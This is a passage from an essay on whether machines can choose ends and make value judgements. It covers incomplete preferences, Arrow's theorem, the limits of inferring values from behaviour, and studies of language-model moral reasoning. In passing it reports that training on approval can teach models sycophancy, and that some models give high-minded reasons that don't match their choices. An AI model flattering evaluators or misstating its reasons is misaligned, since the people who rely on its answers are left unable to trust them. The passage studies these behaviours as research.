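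Whether a machine could help depends on which reading is right. If the woman is only ignorant, a better judge might find the answer she missed. On the other three readings she hasn't missed anything, and more intelligence wouldn't produce an answer. Andersson and Herlitz think at least some cases are like this, because asking experts whether music is a higher art than sculpture wouldn't settle the question.

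### What a maximiser does with a tie that isn't a tie

A single utility function can't represent parity, because if two numbers aren't equal, one must be larger. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. A common alternative is to use a set of utility functions and reject an option only if some other option is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

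In an invented version of the career choice, each job has a score out of 10 for money and another for art. Suppose any weight from 40% to 60% on money is reasonable.

| Job | Money | Art | Total with 40% on money | Total with 60% on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician | 2 | 8 | 5.60 | 4.40 |
| Accountant | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Accountant with $500 more | 8.1 | 3 | 5.04 | 6.06 |
| Selling instruments | 4 | 3 | 3.40 | 3.60 |

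The extra $500 makes accountancy better on both weightings, but accountancy with or without it is not better than music on both. Selling instruments is worse than accountancy on both weightings, so the woman can rule it out. This best fits Broome's vagueness reading, in which each weighting is one way of making "better" precise.

Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any alternative. If the woman can choose only between music and the original accountancy job, neither is optimal but both are maximal. A maximiser could pick either at random. She could also follow a cautious rule and take the option with the highest minimum total, which is accountancy (5.00, against 4.40 for music), but someone would have to justify that much caution.

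Picking any maximal option can also go wrong over time. Suppose the woman has the better-paid accountancy job. She swaps it for music, which isn't worse, and later swaps music for the original, lower-paid accountancy job, which isn't worse than music. She has lost $500 a year through two permissible steps. She can avoid this if she remembers what she gave up and refuses anything worse, but then her choices depend on her history as well as on the options available.

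An AI system with one fixed utility function would not detect the difficulty. If it gave money a weight of 45%, it would recommend music, by 5.30 to 5.25. At 46%, it would recommend accountancy, by 5.30 to 5.24. The user would get a definite answer either way, and might not realise that it depended on a one-point difference in the weight on money that nobody could justify.

Chang doubts that being maximal is always enough to make a choice rational. According to Kozlovski, she thinks that people facing options on a par can give themselves a new reason to choose one by committing to it. The woman can become someone for whom art matters more than security. Kozlovski concludes that people who let an AI system make such choices give up some of their power to shape who they are. He thinks that people should decide what to delegate by whether a decision has a right answer to find, rather than by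 its stakes or whether it is personal.

A Humean can reply that Chang's commitment is just a new desire. The woman could have committed herself to accountancy with equal reason, so reasoning seems unable to settle the choice. Chang would answer that a commitment differs from a craving because it gives the woman a standard she can later fail to meet, as when she stops practising. Someone who stops wanting a cigarette hasn't failed to meet any standard. This difference is real, but the Humean can accept it because it doesn't help the woman choose which commitment to make.

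Kozlovski's conclusion is also stronger for careers than for other hard choices. Most people could let a machine pick between two equally appealing lunches without losing part of themselves. A hospital board's choice of priorities is a harder case, because the commitment would belong to a whole community and particular patients would bear the harms.

### Working out an end while pursuing it

Decision theory begins with preferences that a person already has. Henry Richardson argued in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people also reason their way to ends, mostly by making vague ones more specific. Aristotle remarked that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. But she may well deliberate about what would count as healing for a patient who will never walk again, which is different from looking for a means to heal.

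Suppose a woman wants to look after her elderly father and begins by washing and feeding him herself. He hates it, and they quarrel. She decides that looking after him should mean arranging a good nurse and visiting him as his daughter. She is still pursuing the end of looking after him, but she has changed her view of what it involves. She hasn't just found a more efficient means, because what she first had in mind included doing the work herself. Richardson thinks such changes can be rational when the more specific end fits better with the person's other commitments. But if she decided that looking after her father meant sending him money and never calling, her brother could fairly say that she wasn't looking after him any more.

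A Humean could reply that the daughter always wanted her father to be comfortable and to stay close to him, and that the quarrels taught her which arrangement would achieve both. That may be true of some people, but a Humean who says it about everyone is doing what Broome warned about with outcomes, since any change of mind can be redescribed as the discovery of an older desire. A stronger reply is that fitting ends together is only a kind of consistency, which moderate Humeans already accept. An arsonist could also refine his ends until they fitted together, so Richardson's account doesn't guarantee that people who reason well about ends will arrive at good ones.

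His account adds to the couple's difficulty with their architect, because if ends become specific only when someone tries to pursue them, whoever pursues them will partly specify them. An AI system that managed the father's care would have to decide whether his complaints were a reason to change the routine or the idea of what care was for.

The courier's employer couldn't list everything that mattered on the road. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that nobody could compute a complete utility function for the real world either, because too many variables interact.

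### Deciding for many people at once

So far each set of ends has belonged to one person. When a decision affects many people, someone has to combine their preferences, and this can fail even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three councillors rank three projects.

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Library | Pool | Park |
| Beth | Pool | Park | Library |
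| Carol | Park | Library | Pool |

The library beats the pool, the pool beats the park, and the park beats the library, each by two votes to one. The council has circular preferences, although no councillor does. If the chair puts the library against the pool first and the winner against the park, the park wins. She can make any of the three win by changing the order.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't only a fault of majority voting. Suppose a rule turns people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. It can't meet all of these conditions:

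- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Three councillors voting by majority won't produce a cycle if the options lie along one scale, such as the size of a budget, and each councillor likes a budget less the further it is from her favourite. But Arrow's theorem shows that a rule that has to handle all possible rankings must give up one of the theorem's conditions, and people can reasonably disagree about which.

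One response is to use more information than rankings provide. Suppose each councillor gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third. All three projects then tie at 3 points. If we double Beth's numbers, the pool gets 5 points, the park 4 and the library 3.

If these points are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Beth's unit is arbitrary, so doubling her points changes the decision without changing the preferences they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two people can have the same ranking and the same attitudes to lotteries while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. Adding Amir's and Beth's utilities therefore requires a further decision about how much a unit of hers counts against a unit of his. Giving everyone the same range, from 0 to 2, is also a decision, since it treats someone who hardly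 cares about the result like someone who cares a great deal.

A Humean can accept all of this, because Arrow's theorem limits how people can combine ends and doesn't show that any of those ends is rational or irrational. The council could choose a voting rule in advance, and that choice would express another of its ends. But anyone who tells a machine to "do what the council wants" assumes that there is something the council wants. With these three councillors, the machine would have to choose a voting rule before it could obey.

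### How far the boundary is principled

Once people have settled on the outcomes, their utilities and their probabilities, finding the best option is arithmetic, and anyone can check it without sharing the values it starts from. The boundary between choosing these inputs and calculating from them is as principled as the one between a proof's premises and its steps. But it leaves less to the machine than people usually mean by "finding the means", because the calculation doesn't include deciding which differences between outcomes count, what a vague end requires in a new situation, or how much one person's unit of utility is worth relative to another's.

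The stronger claim, that reason has nothing to contribute to the choice of ends, doesn't follow from the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed only consistent preferences in order to measure them, so they didn't have to ask where the preferences came from or whether they were good. This doesn't show that those questions are senseless. Humeans have independent arguments for their view and can answer each of the objections without contradicting themselves, but they must then accept as rational anyone whose strange preferences form a neat enough pattern, including people whose choices depend on which shares appear side by side.

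Even if the Humeans are right that reason can't choose ends, that gives people no advantage over machines, because on their view human reason can't choose them either. People would have to claim the choice on other grounds, such as that the lives and desires at stake are theirs. If Broome is right, some preferences are mistaken in themselves, and a machine might learn to avoid them. Someone would need a way to check its answers to find out whether it had.

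## Whether value judgements can be scored as right or wrong

People already have a way to check proofs. Developers can train a model on the attempts that pass, as OpenAI did with its 2022 theorem prover, so even a system that fails 999 times out of 1,000 can improve. Test suites provide a similar check for software, but a less reliable one, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests don't cover.

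Now suppose a developer asks a model for 1,000 recommendations about how much extra weight the hospital should give a worse-off patient's years. No program can pick out the good ones. If people rate them and the developer trains the model on the favourites, the model will get better at writing recommendations that people rate highly. To score whether the recommendations are right, the developer needs a ground truth, meaning a set of answers to treat as correct. The obvious candidates are what most people think, what experts think, what raters approve of, and what people do.

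### Opinion, expertise and approval

Agreement with majority opinion shows that a judgement is popular, not that it is right. A machine that matched majority opinion in a slave-owning society might have defended slavery, and no calculation could have exposed the error, as it could if a machine repeated people's most common mistakes in arithmetic. A majority answer also hides how divided people are. If 55% of people would treat the worse-off patient, scoring by majority opinion counts the other 45% as wrong, just as it would someone who approved of torture for fun. *Governing AI through character* (2026) uses the term "moral compression" for turning disagreements of this kind into a score, label or ranking.

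Experts have usually considered more objections than the public has, but they also disagree with each other. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, would mark different answers as correct. People also can't identify the best moral judges without already having some idea of which judgements are good.

AI systems disagree in much the same way. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas in which three models vote on whether each response leans towards duty or towards good consequences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have broken a duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. These results show how the models differ, but to judge which model is better, somebody would first have to decide how often duty should outweigh good consequences.

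The studies of perceived moral expertise suggest that raters' approval depends on presentation as well as content. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed less with a justification if they believed that an AI system had written it, whether or not one had. Training on approval can also teach a model sycophancy, which *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes as giving answers that appeal to evaluators rather than true ones.

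### How scores could rise without any progress

These three measures could all improve while the machine stayed the same. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, accepts that people's value judgements are fallible, so a machine could do better without being perfect, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether it had. Developers can train a machine to predict how people will answer moral questions. The better it predicts, the more tempted people are to accept its answers, because thinking about what is good takes time and effort. Their opinions then drift towards the machine's predictions.

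Suppose a model agrees with the majority on 70 out of 100 dilemmas. People consult it often over the next ten years, and the majority adopts its answer on 20 of the other 30. The model now scores 90, although nobody has changed it.

Chess players have also learned to defer to machines, and Prewitt thinks they were right to. Chess has fixed rules and a definite result, so players can be sure that the best programs play better than they do. People who defer to machines about values can't tell whether they are improving, as chess players did, or are more like the followers of a demagogue. Prewitt expects scores either to rise sharply because people defer, or to level off near the human level because enough people keep thinking for themselves. He would count levelling off as a success for the culture.

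Researchers could detect some of this drift by keeping the original answers, against which the model would still score 70. They could also question people who had never used the model. But if the 20 changes of mind were improvements, the original answer key would mark the model's correct answers as wrong. The comparison would show that people's judgements had moved closer to the model's, but not whether they had improved.

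Prewitt also argues that choosing a test already involves a value judgement, because any test of beauty assumes that beauty is something the test can capture. He concludes that efforts to measure AI's moral and artistic judgement "will never tell us anything worth taking seriously". That conclusion is too strong, because his argument works well against tests that measure agreement with people, but some tests measure other things. For example, a model that gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question has a fault, and it would still have that fault if everybody started deferring to it.

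### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Economists often trust what people do more than what they say. AI researchers have a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers their reward function, the numbers that represent how much they value each action in each situation. Because people make mistakes, the program has to work out both what a person wants and how well they pursue it, from behaviour that depends on both.

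Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't settle both. They call the person's way of choosing a planner, *p*. It takes her reward function, *R*, and produces a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

They assume that the program already knows π perfectly, so more observation wouldn't help, but it still has to split π into *p* and *R*. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say which numbers they are. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

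Suppose a hospital committee has always given the treatment slot to the worse-off patient. Here are three explanations of its behaviour.

| Value of treating the worse-off patient | Value of treating the other patient | How the committee chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It picks the option with the highest value |
| −1 | 0 | It picks the option with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | It follows a fixed policy, whatever the values are |

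All three explanations predict the same decisions. But a machine designed to give the committee what it valued would treat the worse-off patient if it used the first explanation and the other patient if it used the second. The third would give it no basis for choosing between them.

The problem extends beyond these three. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any values. Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

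### Why simpler explanations don't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

This fails because any explanation has to reproduce the committee's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. If that program has 10,000 characters, the explanations in the table have only slightly more. The third, for example, just adds "and it values nothing" to the policy. The first gives a value of 1 to whatever the committee does, so every decision counts as exactly what the committee wanted, even if the committee misread a file and treated the wrong patient.

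A sensible explanation would be that the committee wants to treat the worse-off patient but makes mistakes when its members are tired and gives in to families who complain. It would have to specify which decisions were mistakes and how bad they were. That might take 12,000 characters, and a program that selects for short explanations would reject it.

Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, someone could reverse the sign of every value and reverse the committee's way of choosing to match. The reversed explanation would be only a few characters longer and would predict the same behaviour. So simplicity is barely any help in telling a person's values from their exact opposites.

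Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the strange explanations are close to the simplest possible, and that the reversed one is about as simple as the original, provided the programming language can express steps such as "reverse the sign" briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. Their evidence is that judgements of what is irrational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating values from mistakes. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem remains, because the reversed explanation is enough to cause it.

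### Which assumptions would help

The program therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, which is that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to:

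exp(β × *U*(*c*))

where *U*(*c*) is the expected utility of the choice and β is how reliably the person picks what she values. Suppose a woman values tea at 6 and coffee at 5. If β is 1, she will pick tea about 73% of the time. If β is 3, she will pick it about 95% of the time, and if β is 0, she may as well toss a coin.

If β is −1 and she values tea at 5 and coffee at 6, the formula again predicts tea 73% of the time. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but no number of observed choices could prove it. The formula also treats mistakes as random, so if the woman always orders the first item on the menu, the program may conclude that she values getting the first item.

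Another approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent, Bob, is playing with great confidence. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have worked out from his manner that she will probably lose. These aims are opposites, but someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which one she had. They would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that also requires interpretation.

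People routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A language model might pick up many of the same assumptions from human writing. But writing is also behaviour, and learning someone's values from what she writes requires assuming that she more or less means it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as a case of Hume's problem about "is" and "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants is a fact about her. Even if researchers learned exactly what the committee values, they would still need an argument that it values the right things.

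### The case against aiming at preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a complete and accurate list of everyone's preferences would be the wrong target, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A nurse may prefer to treat Patient A because she believes he has waited longer. If the records show that he hasn't, she will change her mind, but a machine that learned only her preference would go on favouring him.

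They add that preferences change over time, and that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable. The arsonist's preferences, for example, were consistent. Common training methods also often don't separate a judgement about one standard from an overall preference. A rater asked which of two answers is more honest may pick the one she likes better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A hospital's system would have different standards from a novelist's writing assistant. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

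This proposal would give examiners a standard to mark against, but much of the difficulty would return when people negotiated that standard. Patients might all agree that the hospital should give "due weight" to the worse-off but disagree about whether that means a weight of 1.5. An examiner marking the system's decisions would then have to apply her own view of what the phrase requires. The most powerful negotiators might also get the standards they wanted, so agreement on a standard doesn't prove that it is fair.

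### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities propose testing what a model's answers depend on. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they adapted this from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares performance without competence to copying a neighbour's answers in an exam.

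The first difficulty Haas and colleagues identify is the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have probably already seen the standard dilemmas and philosophers' comments on them, so the researchers want tests with unfamiliar cases. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This looks a little like incest, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemned the donation as incest might only be reacting to words usually associated with forbidden acts.

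The answer to a moral question also depends on many considerations at once. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but most people would make an exception for a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues would change such details one at a time and check whether the model's answer changes only when it should. They would also vary the wording and format, because earlier researchers found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

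Cultural differences are harder to deal with. The paper suggests a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university and a co-author, says of today's models, "You can perform well but not understand". He doesn't think they have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

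Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that several models were worse than people at picking out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases.

Testing for competence reduces the need for ground truth but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide which outputs are appropriate and which considerations are relevant. That is easy for the day of the week but much harder for the hospital's patients, because the disagreement is about whether A's lifelong illness should count.

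### What a score would mean

Whether a score could be correct, as well as useful, depends on what moral judgements are. Philosophers have three main kinds of answer.

Moral realists believe that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, there may be a right weight for A's years, and a score could in principle measure how close the board came to it. But the existence of a right weight doesn't guarantee a way to measure it. Some realists think that goodness consists of ordinary facts, such as how well people's lives go, so research might help find the weight. Others think people discover moral truths by careful reflection, in which case they can check a machine's reflection only against their own. Prewitt's argument is compatible with realism, since he thinks there may be a truth about values that people can't measure because they are too involved in it.

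Constructivists think the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure would produce. In the best-known example, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. On this view, value judgements could be scored, and a machine might even be able to calculate the scores.

But people can follow the same procedure and get different results. Suppose you have an equal chance of being A or B. If the hospital treats B, you can expect 2.5 years on average (half of 5). If it treats A, you can expect 2 (half of 4). The economist John Harsanyi thought people in this position should maximise this average, which favours B. Rawls thought they should care most about the worst position, which favours A. Other constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think the right answer for each person depends on the values that person starts with, so different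 people might need different answer keys.

Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan, rather than describing a fact. If so, giving a judgement eight out of ten would be a way of approving of it. Scoring could still have a point, because expressivists can call moral judgements true or mistaken, as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have both argued. But they would do so from the standpoint of their own values, so two examiners could give different marks without either having overlooked anything.

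People who hold any of the three views can agree to mark down a judgement that depends on a false belief or contradicts another judgement by the same person, which makes some kinds of test possible.

### Marking without an answer key

Universities mark philosophy essays without a list of correct conclusions. An examiner can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion she rejects, because she considers whether the argument is consistent, how it deals with objections, and whether it takes account of the relevant facts. Academic referees and appeal courts do something similar. If people can assess each other's judgement this way, they can presumably assess a machine's.

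In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that most studies of models' moral competence rely on a ground truth even though reasonable people disagree. They recommend testing for reasonableness and consistency. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't use human answers as its baseline, and mentions work that tests whether a model's justification survives scrutiny. Other tests, such as MoReBench, use lists of weighted criteria called rubrics.

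The hospital could apply all of this to its model. It could estimate the weight the model's choices implied, much as it could estimate the implied threshold for treating an infection, and check whether the weight stayed the same when a case was rewritten in a different style.

The hospital could also raise objections to the model's answer. A good judge changes her mind if an objection is sound, and otherwise explains why she won't. A sycophantic model might accept every objection, so the hospital would need to include some bad ones. It could also change one fact, such as whether the patient would be conscious during the extra years, and check whether the model's answer reflected the change.

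These tests would catch many poor judges, and they largely avoid Prewitt's problem, since a model doesn't become more consistent when people defer to it. But examiners mark an essay on its argument, so students can get top marks for defending opposite conclusions. Nobody has to act on either conclusion, whereas the hospital has to treat one patient and turn the other away.

Tests of consistency and skill at answering objections wouldn't exclude the arsonist. He would fail a test of sensitivity to relevant facts, but only because the examiners had already decided that other people's suffering was relevant. Almost everybody accepts that, so tests of this kind can cover quite a lot of ethics before people seriously disagree.

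Marks for noticing relevant facts and answering objections don't show which weight is right. Suppose one model consistently gives A's years a weight of 1.2 and another gives them 1.5. Both notice every relevant fact and answer every objection thoughtfully, but the first recommends treating B and the second recommends treating A. They could get identical marks, and the hospital would still have to choose between their recommendations.

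## Whether skill in mathematics and code predicts skill in moral reasoning

Even if marks for moral reasoning can't settle the hospital's choice of weight, they can help test whether skill at formal tasks carries over. If proofs and value judgements draw on the same ability, models that are better at mathematics should tend to score better on moral reasoning too. Researchers have compared the two kinds of score, and have also trained models on mathematics or code alone and looked for changes in their other behaviour.

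### Marking 1,000 dilemmas

The main comparison is in *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. Fifty-three people with qualifications or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote its rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules so that sick children get scarce medicine.

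The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, with weights from −3 to +3. A rubric for the hospital's two patients might give 3 points for noticing that A has been ill since childhood, 2 for explaining how that bears on B's larger gain, and −3 for suggesting that the doctors hide the decision from the families. A model gets credit for how it reasons, whichever patient it favours. To check this, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to argue for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sides' best arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, so the rubrics didn't noticeably favour either conclusion.

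Those scores also show that the rubrics are demanding. Experts who tried to reason well in about 500 words still fell far short of full marks, so a middling score doesn't show that a model reasons worse than they do.

The researchers then marked the thinking traces of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. A thinking trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, where they satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on average. They did worst at "logical process", the rubrics' term for explaining how different considerations bear on each other and making reasonable trade-offs. The paper's text gives an average of 41.5% for this, but the individual scores in its table average 47.9%.

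Chiu and colleagues compared the models' overall scores with their results on four rankings: AIME 25 for competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, Humanity's Last Exam for difficult questions in many subjects, and Chatbot Arena for users' preferences. All the correlations were between −0.245 and 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers concluded that none of these rankings can predict how well a model reasons about moral dilemmas.

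For a further 150 dilemmas, experts wrote rubrics for reasoning within a single ethical theory. The models averaged 65.9 for Kant's theory, 64.8 for utilitarianism and 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics. Their lowest average, 56.7, was for a theory that derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Because that theory also has plenty of rules, the scores are weak evidence that models are better at rules than at practical wisdom.

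### What 14 models can show

A correlation based on 14 models is very imprecise. The measured correlation is 0.216, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.67. The data are therefore compatible with either a fairly strong link between skill in mathematics and skill in moral reasoning or no link.

All 14 models were also strong, and a relationship that holds across a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. For example, age predicts reading ability well among schoolchildren, but not among pupils born in the same month. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so none of them produced the proofs of autumn 2026.

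The scores depend heavily on what the researchers mark. Longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion, and the smallest model in a family often had the highest score, perhaps because it wrote out steps that a larger model could skip. Chiu and colleagues therefore added a second score that penalises length by multiplying the original score by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters. A score of 60 for traces of 4,000 characters becomes 15, while 45 for traces of 1,500 characters becomes 30. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared.

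Moreover, companies that keep their models closed usually release only a summary of the thinking trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model known for its mathematics, had the lowest score for logical process, at 26.9%. When *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used the same automatic grader to mark models' answers to the same dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13, with 75.1. Its low score may therefore reflect Google's summaries more than the model's reasoning.

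For these reasons, *MoReBench* is much better evidence that success on formal tasks doesn't justify relying on a model's moral reasoning than that skill doesn't transfer between the two. A hospital that has only a model's mathematics score can't use it to predict the model's score for moral reasoning. But the two abilities may still be related, because a study of this size could easily have missed a real connection.

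### When models write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar thought the original test had been unfair to the models. Philosophers had listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write a single answer, and nobody fits every relevant point into one argument. So Zhu and Lazar had each model do the philosophers' task and write its own rubric for 100 of the dilemmas. The grader then checked how many of the philosophers' points each rubric included, giving more weight to important points.

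| Model | Share of the human rubric captured | Score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The first three were frontier models, among the most capable available, and the other four are small and fairly old. The two groups were almost equal at writing rubrics, and LLaMA 3.1 8B even did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small models scored roughly 10 to 18 points lower on open-ended answers.

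This suggests that a model's ability to recognise which considerations matter hardly varies with its general capability, while its ability to organise them into an argument may. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some independent support for the first claim. The study examined the internal activity of three models trained only to continue text, and found that they represented six moral categories, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in distinct but related ways. This pattern appeared early in training and was similar in a model with about a billion adjustable numbers and one with seven billion. A model therefore doesn't seem to need much other skill to learn what people find morally relevant.

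The second half is less secure. When Zhu and Lazar scored open-ended answers to all 500 public dilemmas, two newer small models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored 72.4 and 69.7, level with the frontier models. Zhu and Lazar think newer and older small models differ because of how developers train a model after it has learned to continue text. The newer ones may also be better at mathematics, but Zhu and Lazar didn't compare mathematics scores, so the result doesn't show whether the two abilities improved together.

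Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them against each other. A model could list A's lifelong illness and B's larger gain, and get credit for both, without being able to judge which should count for more.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria were too specific. Chiu and colleagues had told the experts to include only points that most good answers would make, but a criterion might require a model to propose something both "suitable and humane", or to mention a point and also explain how it affects the conclusion. When Zhu and Lazar had AI models rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke this instruction, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with every model gaining between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

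This is a fair criticism of the rubrics, but the new scores are hard to interpret. More general criteria are easier to meet, and a very small model already scores 89, which leaves little room for a model with better judgement to score higher. If practical wisdom depends on particulars, as Aristotle thought, some of the specific criteria may have been testing what a hospital would want to know.

### How far to trust an AI grader

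An AI model, GPT-oss-120b, did the marking in both studies. Chiu and colleagues chose it mainly for its price. GPT-5 agreed slightly better with human experts, scoring 77.5 out of 100 in its worst category against 76.3 for GPT-oss-120b in its own, but it cost about 80 times as much. Agreement among the human experts was high but not perfect.

Random mistakes by the grader would matter very little, because they would mostly cancel out over the 11,450 criteria for the 500 dilemmas, but systematic mistakes would not. Suppose the grader gave credit for weighing two considerations whenever an answer contained the words "on the other hand". Every model whose training had encouraged that phrase would then get a higher score, and adding more dilemmas would not correct the error.

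The grader was also one of the models that Chiu and colleagues scored. In the later study, GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording for the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, although both were among the models tested. This doesn't seem to have given them an advantage, since their scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, close to the average of 18.4. But the models could still share a standard for what a good moral argument sounds like, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it. To detect it, researchers would need people to mark a large sample of the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

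### Advice that changes when it shouldn't

A model that can write an excellent rubric may still be easy to distract. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, morally irrelevant passages before a moral question, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. The idea came from psychology experiments in which people seemed less helpful near a noisy lawnmower and more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls.

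Unpleasant passages generally made the models less likely to choose the option that follows common moral rules. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, whose probability of choosing that option fell by over 30% on average, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability in this model, so some of the effect probably came from adding any text at all. Compared with a neutral passage, an unpleasant one reduced the probability by at most slightly more than 10% in any model. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four, showed no significant change when judging other people's behaviour.

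That might mean more capable models are harder to distract. However, the study had only one strong model, and most of the questions required an immediate answer without reasoning. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, reports a different weakness. The models tested preferred inaction to action more strongly than people do, and most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question.

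A model's choice may also not match the reasons it gives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected over 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. It classified the reasons using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. The models' reasons belonged to the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The reasons mostly matched the choices, but some models regularly gave high-stage reasons for what the researchers considered lower-stage choices.

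The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They think models learn from people's ratings to talk like someone with mature moral views, whether or not they reason that way. They have good evidence that models talk this way, but it is harder to establish that the models' choices don't match their talk. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons and thought that two people at the same stage could choose differently, so it is questionable to call a choice low-stage without considering the reason for it. AI models also did the classifying, and nobody checked their classifications against those of human markers.

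The mismatch was smallest in large models with extra training in reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. Developers train such models largely on problems with checkable answers, so this is weak evidence that practice on formal tasks makes a model's moral answers more coherent. But these models were also among the largest in the study, and their size could equally explain the smaller mismatch.

### Acting against its own judgement

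*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that compares a model's choices with the model's own opinion, so nobody has to decide which choice is right. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of questions about the same situation. One question asks the model being tested what a person in the situation ought to do, and the other puts the model in that person's place and asks it to choose.

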